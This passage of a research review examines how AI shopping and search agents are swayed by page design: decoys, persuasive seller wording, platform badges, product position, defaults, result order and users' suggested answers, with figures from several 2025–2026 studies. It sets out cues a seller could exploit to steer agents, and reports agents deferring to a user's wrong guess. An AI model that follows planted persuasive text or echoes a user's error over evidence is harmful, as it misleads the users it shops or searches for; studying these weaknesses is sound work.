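Sher and McKenzie's objection that word choice can convey information applies most directly to the return-rate test. GPT-4o's choices would be sensible on these grounds only if the information conveyed by the wording were worth about $29 on a $130 pair of headphones.

An invented example gives a sense of what this requires. Suppose that half of all headphones are good and half are poor. Sellers of good ones write "keep" 80% of the time, and sellers of poor ones write it 60% of the time. The chance that a pair is good is then

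0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57% after "keep", and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 33% after "returns".

If a good pair is worth $40 more than a poor one, the 24-point difference is worth about $9.50. To justify the $29 premium, a good pair would have to be worth about $122 more, nearly the full price, even though both pairs have the same specifications and ratings. The objection is stronger if sellers of good headphones never mention returns, because the required gap then falls to about $46. The wording could therefore justify part of the premium, but justifying all of it requires strong assumptions about how sellers write.

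An experimenter could test this by telling the agent that software had assigned the two sentences at random. Any remaining preference could not be an inference about the seller. Buecheler and colleagues did not say in their prompt where the sentences came from, so a model could have made that inference. The number-format results fit either explanation. A seller's choice between "25%" and "1 in 4" carries almost no information, so it would not affect a model that treated the wording as evidence or one that simply reacted to words like "returns".

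Wang's experiment includes a better test, because in some trials the listing showed that the praised tool could not do the job. One request needed 15 search results, and the praised tool returned at most 5. Praise may be weak evidence that a tool is well made, but it doesn't change that limit. GPT-5.4 nano chose the inadequate search tool 8% of the time without praise and 68% with it. Across four kinds of task with a numerical limit, praise raised the model's rate of choosing the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. GPT-5.4 mini faced two of the four, and its rate rose from 0% to 21%.

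These choices are errors under any interpretation, but they involved only numerical limits. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however strongly the tool was praised. The mistakes were most common where the comparison took some work, for example when the request was for a five-minute job and one tool's limit was in seconds. Wang separated numerical limits from other limits after seeing the data, and both models are small.

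The models do give some weight to the source of a claim. In Wang's exploratory experiment, a "Sponsored" label on the sales-heavy listing cut its share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. Those four included both of the GPT-5.4 models that had picked tools unable to do the job after reading unlabelled praise for them.

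## How the effects compare with other page cues and with human shoppers

A decoy, a "was" price or a flattering sentence appears alongside ratings, prices and badges. Whether its effect counts as large depends partly on how strongly agents respond to those other cues, and on how people respond to the same page.

### ABxLab's two-product test

Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab, software that intercepts each web page and edits its HTML before the agent reads it. It can change a price or insert a sentence in an existing shop. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, but the 17 models they tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier.

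Each agent began with two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add "the best product" to the shopping cart within ten actions. It read the HTML of whatever part of the page was in view and saw no images. The two products came from the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and approval ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale. In two thirds of the trials, one page had one of ten notes added under the product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a line naming the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Fifty pairs, ten notes and three conditions (no note, a note on the first product or a note on the second) made 1,500 trials per model. Further tests brought the total to over 80,000. Thirty people recruited online each made 50 choices, covering the same 1,500 trials.

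The effects are in percentage points, and each is the gap between how often an agent chose products with a feature and how often it chose products without it. With two products, an effect of 60 points means a split of 80% to 20%, and the maximum is 100. The averages below come from the published figures for each model:

| Feature of the product | Average of 17 models | Range across models | People |
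|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 48 | 3 to 81 | 5 |
| Lower price | 22 | −1 to 34 | 9 |
| Favoured by a note | 15 | −4 to 37 | 10 |
| Viewed first | 5 | −35 to 89 | 4 |

Ratings had by far the largest effect. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the higher-rated product by a margin of 81 percentage points, or about nine times in ten. The two models that hardly responded to ratings, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, chose largely by the order in which they saw the products. Among people, only the effect of the notes was statistically significant.

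The Wirecutter note had the largest effect of the ten, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim. Some of the notes change the offer itself, so they are not nudges. A free second item halves the price of each, and "This product cannot be returned" removes a right that may matter to a buyer. Cherep and colleagues checked whether the free-item offer worked only where a second item would be useful. With ratings and prices equal, its effect was 58 points for consumables such as cookies and 49 points for durable goods such as mirrors and video projectors. Few people who ask for a projector want two, so the agents seem to have given little weight to whether a second item would be useful.

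### When the products are nearly tied

The notes had more influence when the products differed less in other ways. Their average effect was 15 points for ordinary pairs and 20 points for pairs with equal ratings. When the experimenters also made the prices equal, it rose to 32 points. This last comparison is the cleanest because it used the same product pairs. For GPT-5 the effect rose from 22 to 53 points, and for o3 from 19 to 48.

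Price had a similar effect. Llama 4 Maverick preferred the cheaper product by 30 points in ordinary pairs and by 93 points when ratings were equal, although the two sets of trials used different products. Cherep and colleagues infer that agents choose by rating if ratings differ, then by price, and by persuasive text only if both are equal. The direction of a difference mattered more than its size. Once one product was clearly cheaper, further price cuts had little effect. Chu and Hou similarly found that the smallest discount they tried produced most of the effect.

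The hierarchy cannot be strict, because notes also affected some models when ratings and prices differed. In the price-equivalent audit, GPT-4o kept choosing headphones with the strongest best-seller claim until they cost about 21% more. But the hierarchy fits the broad pattern, and it suggests that experiments with matched products overstate how much a cue would affect choices in an ordinary shop.

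Cherep and colleagues also ran a smaller check with three products instead of two, using 20 sets of products and six models. The highest-rated product had an advantage of 74 to 98 points, and the cheapest had an advantage of 42 to 57 points. A note added only 5 to 25 points, which was less than with two products for five of the six models. Position effects changed direction for some models. GPT-5 favoured the first product by 17 points when there were two, but disfavoured it by 31 points when there were three. The third product was an ordinary alternative, so this was not a test of decoys. The result does indicate that position could badly distort such a test, since a change of that size is several times the average attraction effect in people.

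### What happens when the user states a preference

In these trials the agent was told only that the user wanted the best product. In a separate experiment with six models, Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user's preferences. When the user was described as distrusting expert recommendations, the notes had almost no effect and occasionally counted against the product. When the user was described as valuing such recommendations highly, the agents almost always followed the note and mostly ignored price and rating.

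Sentences about price and ratings worked the same way. An agent told that the user had a tight budget chose the cheaper product and gave little weight to anything else. Cherep and colleagues say on their project page that preferences act "almost like hard rules".

Someone who asks a friend to buy headphones on a tight budget would still expect the friend to spend two dollars more on a much better pair. An agent that treats the budget as a rule may not spend the extra money, but sellers also have less room to influence it.

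### Eight products on a results page

Two products in separate tabs are an unusual way to shop. ACES, the mock store in which Allouah and colleagues ran their randomised trials, comes closer to an ordinary results page, with eight products in two rows of four. Their fitted model gives each product a utility:

U = position effect + badge effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(reviews) + product constant + random term.

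The product constant covers everything else about a listing, such as its brand and photograph. Adding an amount x to a product's utility multiplies the odds of choosing it by exp(x). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge, with which the platform endorses a product, adds 1.060, so the odds rise by a factor of 2.89. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With the badge, its share becomes

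0.1 × 2.89 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.89) = 24%.

The same calculation gives the share that this product would reach after other changes:

| Change to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Move from bottom to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
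| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Scarcity badge | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The platform controls its endorsement and the product's position, and both had more effect than a 10% price cut for every model. Sellers control less, but they could still gain from buying an advertisement. The "Sponsored" badge makes a product less likely to be chosen if its position stays the same, but an advertisement that also moves the product from the bottom row to the top is predicted to raise its share of Claude's choices from 10% to about 25%. Only Gemini was reliably less likely to choose a product with the scarcity badge.

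ACES also tested the wording of product descriptions. In each category, a second language model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, and was told not to invent features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of category and model. In the rest, the gains ranged from 9 to 24 points, with the largest for an iPhone cover.

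These figures describe models from 2025. The latest version of the study covers newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and finds that a model update can drastically change products' market shares. Agents tend to concentrate their purchases on a few products and never choose some of the others, so a seller could lose most of its sales when a developer releases a new model, even if the page stays the same. Newer models do better on simple tests with one clearly best product, but position effects remain strong and differ between versions. These effects also persist when the agent receives a plain text list instead of a web page.

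### Decoys, anchors and wording on the same scale

Affonso's simulation assumed that a decoy adds 0.40 to the target's utility, which is close to the average effect in people. As a rough estimate from the ACES model, that would raise the 10% product's share to about 14%. Twice as many reviews would raise it by about the same amount, and an extra tenth of a star would raise it more. If agents respond to decoys about as people do, adding a decoy would help a product, but moving the product to the top row would help much more.

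The comparison for reference prices is even more speculative. A real 10% price cut raises the product's share from 10% to about 12%. A "was" price would produce the same increase only if it were as effective as a real saving, but the seller would not have to lower the actual price.

The evidence for wording effects is better. In the audit, GPT-4o chose the headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" 72% of the time at equal price, a gap of 44 points on ABxLab's scale. The average ABxLab note shifted the same model's choices by 62 points when ratings and prices were equal. Restating a return rate therefore had perhaps two thirds of the effect of adding a claim or an offer, which is large for a sentence that contains no new fact. This ratio is approximate because the two experiments used different products and page formats. Both also used closely matched products, so the smaller gains from rewriting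 descriptions in ACES are probably a better guide to ordinary shopping.

### A game with hidden prizes

On a shopping page, it is often unclear which product the agent should have chosen. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, PNAS, June 2026) avoided this problem by using a scored game, adapted from a task that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each containing prizes of unknown value. The player loses points for each value revealed, so a good player reveals only enough to find a good basket.

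The study added four kinds of nudge to the game. It preselected a basket as the default, suggested a random basket early or late in the game, made some prizes cheaper to reveal, or revealed in advance the prizes that a model of human choice identified as most useful. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports results for 14 models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Claude 3 to 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 to 2.5 families, with about 300 to 340 trials per model for each nudge:

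| Nudge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the default basket | 88% | 99–100% for several |
| Accepted an early random suggestion | 35% | Much higher for many |
| Accepted a late random suggestion | 25% | 7–13% for some |
| Followed a highlight on a poor choice | 57% | 83–100% for most |

Both groups accepted the default at a high rate, so their outcomes may differ little. Suppose the default basket is worth 100 points and anyone who rejects it ends up with 80. A model that always accepts gets 100 points, and people who accept 88% of the time average 97.6. If the default is worth only 60, the model gets 60 and people average 62.4. Because the model accepts more often, the same cue leaves it 2.4 points ahead of people in the first case and 2.4 behind in the second.

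In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), people were not especially discerning about defaults either, accepting good and bad ones equally often. But they were better than any of the models at recognising whether a highlighted prize was worth following. The misleading highlights are therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the models than the defaults are.

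Some models were less compliant than people. In the earlier version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted defaults less often than people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted none unless it had first seen examples of human play. The researchers described Gemini as hypersensitive in the opposite direction, but a model that rejects every default may be following a fixed rule, so this evidence doesn't show that it is easily swayed. The low acceptance of late suggestions is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some reasoning models came closer to human behaviour, though not consistently.

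The models also searched oddly. Some chose a basket without revealing anything, while others spent points on entire rows or columns, or looked only along the left edge or a diagonal. Dolan notes that some still scored about as well as people because the nudge happened to point to a good basket. A developer who checked only the average score could miss this, and the agent would do worse on pages where the nudge pointed to a worse option.

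The game is less like shopping than ABxLab or ACES. The models received it as text, whereas the original was visual, and a preselected basket has no brand, price or reviews. But defaults also affect agents in shops. Halimeh and colleagues report that in the small online grocery, preselecting one of two products raised its share of choices from about 50% to between 86% and 92%, depending on the reasoning setting.

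### Are agents more easily swayed than people?

Cherep and colleagues say that their agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured in ABxLab. They measure overall sensitivity by averaging the size of the responses to order, rating, price and notes. People score about 7 points, and the models score from about 13 to 31. However, this average counts a preference for better-rated products as susceptibility. Ratings make up about two thirds of o3's score, and most users would want an agent to consider them. Cherep and colleagues reply that ratings are often a poor guide to measured quality. This is a fair criticism of agents that treat ratings as decisive, but considering ratings is still not comparable to falling for a slogan.

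The difference between models and people is much smaller for the notes alone. People judged only the ordinary pairs, where nine of the 17 models responded less strongly than people did. The median model's effect was 9 points, compared with 10 for people. Some of the best-known models responded more strongly than people, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 31 to 37 points. The models' effects were much larger in the matched trials, but there is no human comparison for those. People might also rely more on a best-seller claim if the ratings and prices were equal.

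The main difficulty with near-identical products is that a consistent rule for breaking ties can look like an extreme bias. An agent choosing between two equally good pairs of headphones loses nothing by following a badge. But ties cannot explain all the effects. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which tested how models compare candidates and other options in different orders, separates tie-breaking from real distortions of judgement and finds that order can lead a model to choose a strictly inferior option. In ACES, the products differed in price, rating and brand, yet moving one product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of choosing it about fivefold, from 4.5%. The misleading highlights in the PNAS study also steered models towards worse choices.

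Comparing many people with repeated runs of one model can also mislead, because averaging across people can hide individual habits. Some people may prefer whatever they see first and others whatever they see last, and these preferences cancel out. The same happens across the 17 models in ABxLab, whose position effects ranged from −35 to 89 points but averaged about 5, almost the same as the 4 points for people. Each of the 30 participants made 50 choices, so the experimenters could look for strong habits in individuals. Without that analysis, the human average does not establish that a typical person is less affected by order than a typical model.

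For a shop, the comparison with an average person may still be the right one. Agents that run on the same model share its tendencies, so these do not cancel out across thousands of customers. A seller who finds a sentence that sways a popular model can use it on all of those customers' agents. Allouah and colleagues' finding that agents concentrate their purchases on a few products is consistent with this.

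The ABxLab participants also had less at stake than real shoppers, because they judged a series of product pairs in a survey and weren't spending their own money. Someone who clicks through 50 pairs without much thought will appear resistant to every cue, and the participants hardly responded even to ratings. Higher stakes would probably make people look harder at prices and reviews, but might not remove the biases. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

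Cherep and colleagues think people are less sensitive than agents, but the other human studies they cite give mixed support. In a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, an extra half star raised sales by about 5%, and reviews of nudge experiments put the average effect at 6% to 9%. These modest effects support their view. But in an experiment with two options, being first had an effect of around 30%, far more than the 4 points in their own human sample. Order can therefore affect people strongly under some conditions, and an agent's position effect of 20 or 30 points may be within the human range.

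The evidence that agents are more easily swayed than people is therefore strongest for defaults and misleading highlights in the hidden-prize game, and for particular models that respond strongly to endorsements. It is weaker for agents in general. Nobody has compared how decoys or reference prices affect people and current agents choosing among the same products on a shopping page.

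## Where the biases enter in training and browsing

A browsing agent's bad choice can come from the text its model was trained on, or from what the agent reads and skips while shopping. A developer needs to know which, because better training data won't help an agent that never opened the cheaper product's page. Separate studies have examined each stage, and those on training mostly used small or old models because outsiders can rarely examine partly trained versions of leading models.

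Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In finetuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. Instruction tuning is finetuning on requests paired with suitable answers, and developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

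### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3, Mistral 7B and T5 with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, one of which was also trained with human feedback. It tested GPT-4 only for reference, because OpenAI never released its pretrained version.

One study tested three biases, including the effect of decoys. In one decoy problem, the first phone cost $130 and had a quality rating of 40, and the second cost $350 and had a rating of 60. The problem was then repeated with a third phone, which cost $438 and also had a rating of 60. The bias score for decoys was the attraction effect.

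The next test concerned the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour a sure gain over a risky one with a higher average payout. The model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second pair multiplies both probabilities by four. A cautious chooser may reasonably prefer the certain $3,000, but also preferring the $4,000 gamble in the first pair is inconsistent under standard expected-utility theory.

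The last test was for belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. The argument "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but it is easier to accept than the same argument about invented objects.

Itzhak and colleagues found that tuning either introduced these biases or strengthened them. Part of the difference between the tuned and pretrained models may come from how they were measured. The tuned models wrote out their choices, but the pretrained models tended to respond with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities these models gave to each possible answer. A pretrained model that barely follows the question may also show almost no bias because it ignores the options, and tuning could then make the bias appear by teaching the model to compare them.

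### Swapping the instruction data

If tuning brings out a bias, the bias could come from the tuning examples or from something the model had already learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these by swapping the examples between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They chose this pair because its biases had developed differently during the original tuning. In the table, positive scores are in the direction typical of people:

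| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Tuning moved all six scores further from zero, but it moved two of OLMo's in the opposite direction to people's, so it doesn't always make a model's biases more humanlike.

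The researchers then tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the examples, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases, including anchoring and framing. To test anchoring, they asked each model what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.

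Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space, so that models with similar biases lie close together. When they grouped models by pretraining, the average distance was 1.183 within groups and 1.327 between them, so models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer. Models with the same instruction data were only 4% closer. In a more detailed comparison of individual test scenarios, instruction data also had a reliable effect, but again a smaller one than pretraining. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning only adjusts them.

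The evidence supports the ranking of the two influences better than it supports the word "mainly", since 11% is a modest difference. The models differed in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so any of these could explain the grouping. The researchers also finetuned the models by training only a small set of added weights, which may leave more of the original model intact than full finetuning would. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had finetuned in full.

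The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible if pretraining leaves a tendency that appears only after tuning teaches the model to answer questions. In that case, replacing the instruction data would not remove the bias. Neither study covers the long reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks that many agents now undergo, which could change their biases more than either form of tuning did.

### Copying choices from text

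The simplest explanation for how pretraining could produce such a tendency is that models copy the choices they read about. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy choices even when those choices are uninformative or the text calls them biased.

The main test used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchanged one to one. In some prompts, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and made three similar choices. If t is the value they place on a Tenit and n the value they place on a Tana, then 11t > 12n, or t > 1.09n, so they value Tenits more. In other prompts, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This implies only that t > 0.92n, which is also true of someone who values the two equally and takes the larger amount.

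Each model then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When people did prefer one currency, 37.5% of runs followed that preference if doing so cost nothing, and 17.0% followed it when the sure sum was only 5, half of what the lottery paid. The effect was about as strong when the reported choices were uninformative. GPT-4o's written answers always treated those uninformative choices as showing a preference for the currency.

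Best-seller claims can lead to the same mistake. If most shoppers buy $20 headphones instead of a $30 pair, they might still choose the $30 pair at equal prices. An agent that reads "best seller" as a sign of quality may overrate a product that sells well because it is cheap.

Another experiment offered bets on a coin toss, such as winning $6 or losing $5. It measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, with a number λ that is 1 when the two count equally. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, then

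λ = ½ × (6/5 + 6/4) = 1.35.

Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after it read that people in an experiment had avoided such bets, and about 0.94 after it read that people had accepted them. GPT-4o's average moved less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The size of the experiment, 43 participants or 10,583, made almost no difference. Numbers seemed to matter more in the price-equivalent audit, where "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth only 1.3% to GPT-4o, far less than the best-seller claim citing 10,000. But the audit changed the wording along with the number, so the words "best-selling" may explain most of the difference.

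In the final experiment, the models read summaries of scientific papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after a paper that reported 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih say such papers may be self-fulfilling, because describing a bias can induce it. This experiment is weaker evidence than the currency test because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that adopted the paper's figure may have been following that instruction.

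The models copied only from text in the prompt, so the experiments do not establish that they acquired their existing biases by copying their training data. The experiments are more directly relevant to browsing, because a shop page is also text in the prompt. An agent could follow a claim about other customers even if training had given it no particular preference for popular products.

### Screenshots and text

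The format in which an agent receives a page also affects its choices. In the text version of the price-equivalent audit, Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% of those where the added sentence had little value. When the product cards were shown as an image, it almost always chose the first one.

The contrast exaggerates the effect of the image because the 56.3% includes many trials in which a price difference or a strong claim gave the model a reason to choose the second product. GPT-4o also nearly always chose the first of two identical text cards at the same price, and the more attractive photograph in the image test may have been too weak a cue to overcome that tendency. Alternatively, the model may have read the second card less accurately. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the seller listed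 first would benefit either way.

Product order would still affect an agent's choices if screenshots were converted to text. GPT-4o would accept a 25.7% premium for headphones recommended by audio experts when their text card came first, but only 13.1% when it came second.

*Visual Persuasion*, a study cited by Buecheler and colleagues, found that edits to images steered the choices of models that accept images. Much less is known about how a page's format changes the effect of decoys and reference prices. An experiment could test this by giving one agent the same shop as a screenshot, as HTML and as an accessibility tree, with the same decoy or "was" price in each.

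### The order of search results

A browsing agent also decides which results to open, so the order of a list can affect the evidence it reads as well as its final choice. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) report a November study of ten models that recorded both. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that no model could know the answers from training.

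For one question, the agent had to name who had directed a fictional symposium in 2003. Three documents in the collection supported the correct name, two supported a wrong one and the rest were irrelevant. The first page of results always contained one correct, one wrong and one irrelevant document, each with a short preview. The experimenters swapped only the positions of the correct and wrong documents. The agent could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document, and then had to answer.

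Putting the wrong document first made nine of the models more likely to give the wrong name, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points:

| Model | Increase in wrong answers (points) | No answer given | Wrong after opening a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 0% |
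| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 4% |

The last column covers only trials with the wrong document first. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is unclear.

GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials, so its low figure is not good evidence of resistance. An agent told to buy something might not be able to decline.

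Xiao and Yu call this anchoring, but it is an order effect, because no number pulled the answer towards itself.

The models also went wrong at different points. Opus 5 opened a correct document in 58 of the 200 trials with the wrong document first, and never gave the wrong name in those 58. In the other 142 trials it gave the wrong name 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a correct document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. Reading more might help Opus 5 but would probably do little for Sol. This is only suggestive, because the models chose when to open a document, and the trials in which they did may have differed in other ways.

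In a control condition, the models received the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt, so they did not need to search. Changing which document came first had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models, and the data were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 5 points for those nine. The tenth model, Qwen3-Next, showed an effect of 7.5 points.

This does not prove that searching itself causes the order effect, because the two conditions also gave the models different evidence. A model with all five documents can see that three support the correct name and two the wrong one. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant results has one document on each side, and may use their order to break the tie. Xiao and Yu accept that their comparison tests the whole setting, including the effort of opening documents, rather than any single part of it. The effect also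 depended on the search rules, ranging from 7 to 36 points for Opus 5 in earlier versions of the experiment with different limits and result pages.

Showing a shopping agent every product at once might not remove the effect either. In the mock store with eight products on a page, position strongly affected choices even though every product was in view. A choice between a cheaper product and a better one often has no correct answer that a majority of documents can establish, unlike a question about a symposium.

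### Users' guesses and dead ends

An agent's starting point can also come from the user. In another set of collections, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, say they were unsure and ask the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not detectably fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

Most of Luna's errors came from its searches. When a name was suggested, Luna included it in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% without the suggestion. Evidence for the correct answer then appeared in its results in only 20.5% of trials, down from 76%. GLM-5 found and opened that evidence about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, losing 21 points.

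A shopper who asks an agent whether a particular brand is best could cause the same problem if the agent searches only for that brand. The advertisement that gave the shopper the idea would then influence the purchase without the agent seeing it. The effect could be smaller with a real search engine, because the one in the experiment only matched words and so returned documents containing the suggested name.

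Unproductive searches earlier in a session can also make an agent less likely to try a productive line of search. In another test, each agent began with a record of either ten unproductive searches or an equally long record of irrelevant ones. Qwen3-Next tried the productive line of search 87% of the time after the irrelevant record but only 23.5% of the time after the unproductive one. Seven other models showed smaller drops, from 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none.

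Psychologists call a similar human habit the sunk-cost effect, and one explanation is that people feel responsible for their earlier decisions. That explanation fits the agents poorly, because telling them that someone else had done the work made no detectable difference. They seem to have continued whatever pattern was already in the prompt. An agent that has spent ten steps comparing one brand's products might likewise be slow to look at another brand's.

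### Details the agent never checks

An agent can also choose badly because it compares products on too few details. Wadi and Ma, of McGill University, tested this in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop in which a model must request each piece of information separately. Nordqvist's *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (2026) describes their working paper, revised in October, but does not name the eight language models they used.

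In one experiment, the models chose between coffee products. The instruction either asked clearly for the lowest price by weight or described the goal more vaguely, and each request for information was either free or carried a simulated charge of $10. The table gives the average share of sessions in which the models chose the lowest unit price:

| Instruction | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
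|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

The inspection charge lowered performance by 11 points with the specific instruction and by 60 points with the vague one, so the worst result depended on both the charge and the vague instruction. Under those conditions, the models often failed to request the package weight or the cents in the price. If one bag costs $9 for 250 grams and another costs $12 for 400 grams, the second is cheaper by weight, at $30 a kilogram against $36, but an agent that checks only the price will choose the first.

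An agent that requests only the dollars sees $9.99 as $9, so a shop could gain from the familiar tactic of pricing just below a round number, even if the model has no bias in how it judges numbers. Real shops rarely separate dollars from cents, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, though models could still leave out the weight.

The models may have been right to skip these details. Paying $10 to learn the weight of a $12 bag of coffee makes no sense if the aim is to save money, and under a vague instruction the agent has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Under the specific instruction it doesn't, which may be why that instruction preserved most of the models' performance. Opening another page usually takes an agent a little time and computing, worth far less than $10, so the 29% probably overstates how often agents would miss the best unit price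 in practice.

Even a little extra effort to check a product could matter in a long session, particularly if the agent has a limit on its actions. A seller could take advantage by putting the price on the results page and the package weight or delivery charge one click further away. The agent might compare the visible prices correctly and still buy the more expensive coffee, even though every statement on the page was true.

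## What larger models and more reasoning change

A developer who wants an agent to check prices and package weights more carefully can use a larger model or let the model reason longer before it acts. Both usually help in mathematics and programming, where an answer is either right or wrong. It is less clear whether they make an agent less sensitive to how a shop presents its products.

The effect of size is hard to study because companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models. Researchers usually compare a company's main model with its cheaper, faster version, but the two may also differ in training. The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate because an experimenter can change a model's reasoning configuration, the setting that controls how much it reasons, without changing the rest of the model.

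### The grocery experiment

In September 2026, Halimeh and colleagues tested browsing agents in a small online grocery that they had modelled on an earlier experiment with human shoppers. The agent shopped for a user who was planning a meal for friends and needed tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. The shop showed two products of each kind side by side, each with a picture and a short description. They prompted the agent to learn about the products, select its "preferred product" in each category and follow the website's instructions carefully. After picking all six, the agent saw a summary page where it could change its selections before confirming.

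The shop came in three versions: one without a cue, one with preselected products and one with satisfaction labels. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5). For each model and each version of the shop, 100 agents worked with reasoning switched off and another 100 with reasoning set to high. In total, 3,600 agents made 21,600 product choices.

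Before the main experiment, the researchers checked that the reasoning setting made a difference by asking the models to count letters, including the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy". Accuracy over five such questions rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning.

The cues in the shop were counterbalanced, so one with no effect would score about 50%. These are the estimates for all six models together:

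| Cue on the product | Reasoning off | High reasoning | Odds ratio, high against off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% | 0.95 |
| Already selected | 92% | 86% | 0.51 |
| "Highest customer satisfaction" | 96% | 98% | 1.71 |

High reasoning made agents less likely to keep a preselected product and slightly more likely to choose the one with the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. They conclude that reasoning changes which kind of influence works on agents rather than protecting them from influence.

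### Reading the odds ratios

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one condition by its odds in another. Before rounding, the estimate for the preselected product is 92.1% with reasoning off, which gives odds of 92.1/7.9 = 11.7, and 85.6% with high reasoning, which gives odds of 85.6/14.4 = 5.9. Dividing the unrounded high-reasoning odds by the unrounded reasoning-off odds gives a ratio of about 0.51.

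Odds ratios can make small changes look large when probabilities are close to 100%. Halimeh and colleagues describe the effect of reasoning on the satisfaction label as an increase in susceptibility of about 70%, which is correct for the odds. But the rise is only about 1.5 percentage points, or three extra choices in every 200. The change for preselected products is larger in both odds and percentage points, since the share of choices that rejected the default nearly doubled, from 8% to 14%.

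Even so, preselecting a product multiplied the odds that an agent would choose it by about 6 with high reasoning, compared with about 12 with reasoning off.

The percentages are estimates for a typical agent. The raw shares were probably a few points closer to 50%, because agents differed in how readily they followed a cue.

### Differences between the six models

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. The next table gives the estimates for each one, including a few calculated here from the published coefficients:

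| Model | Kept the preselected product, reasoning off → high | Chose the labelled product, reasoning off → high |
|---|---|---|
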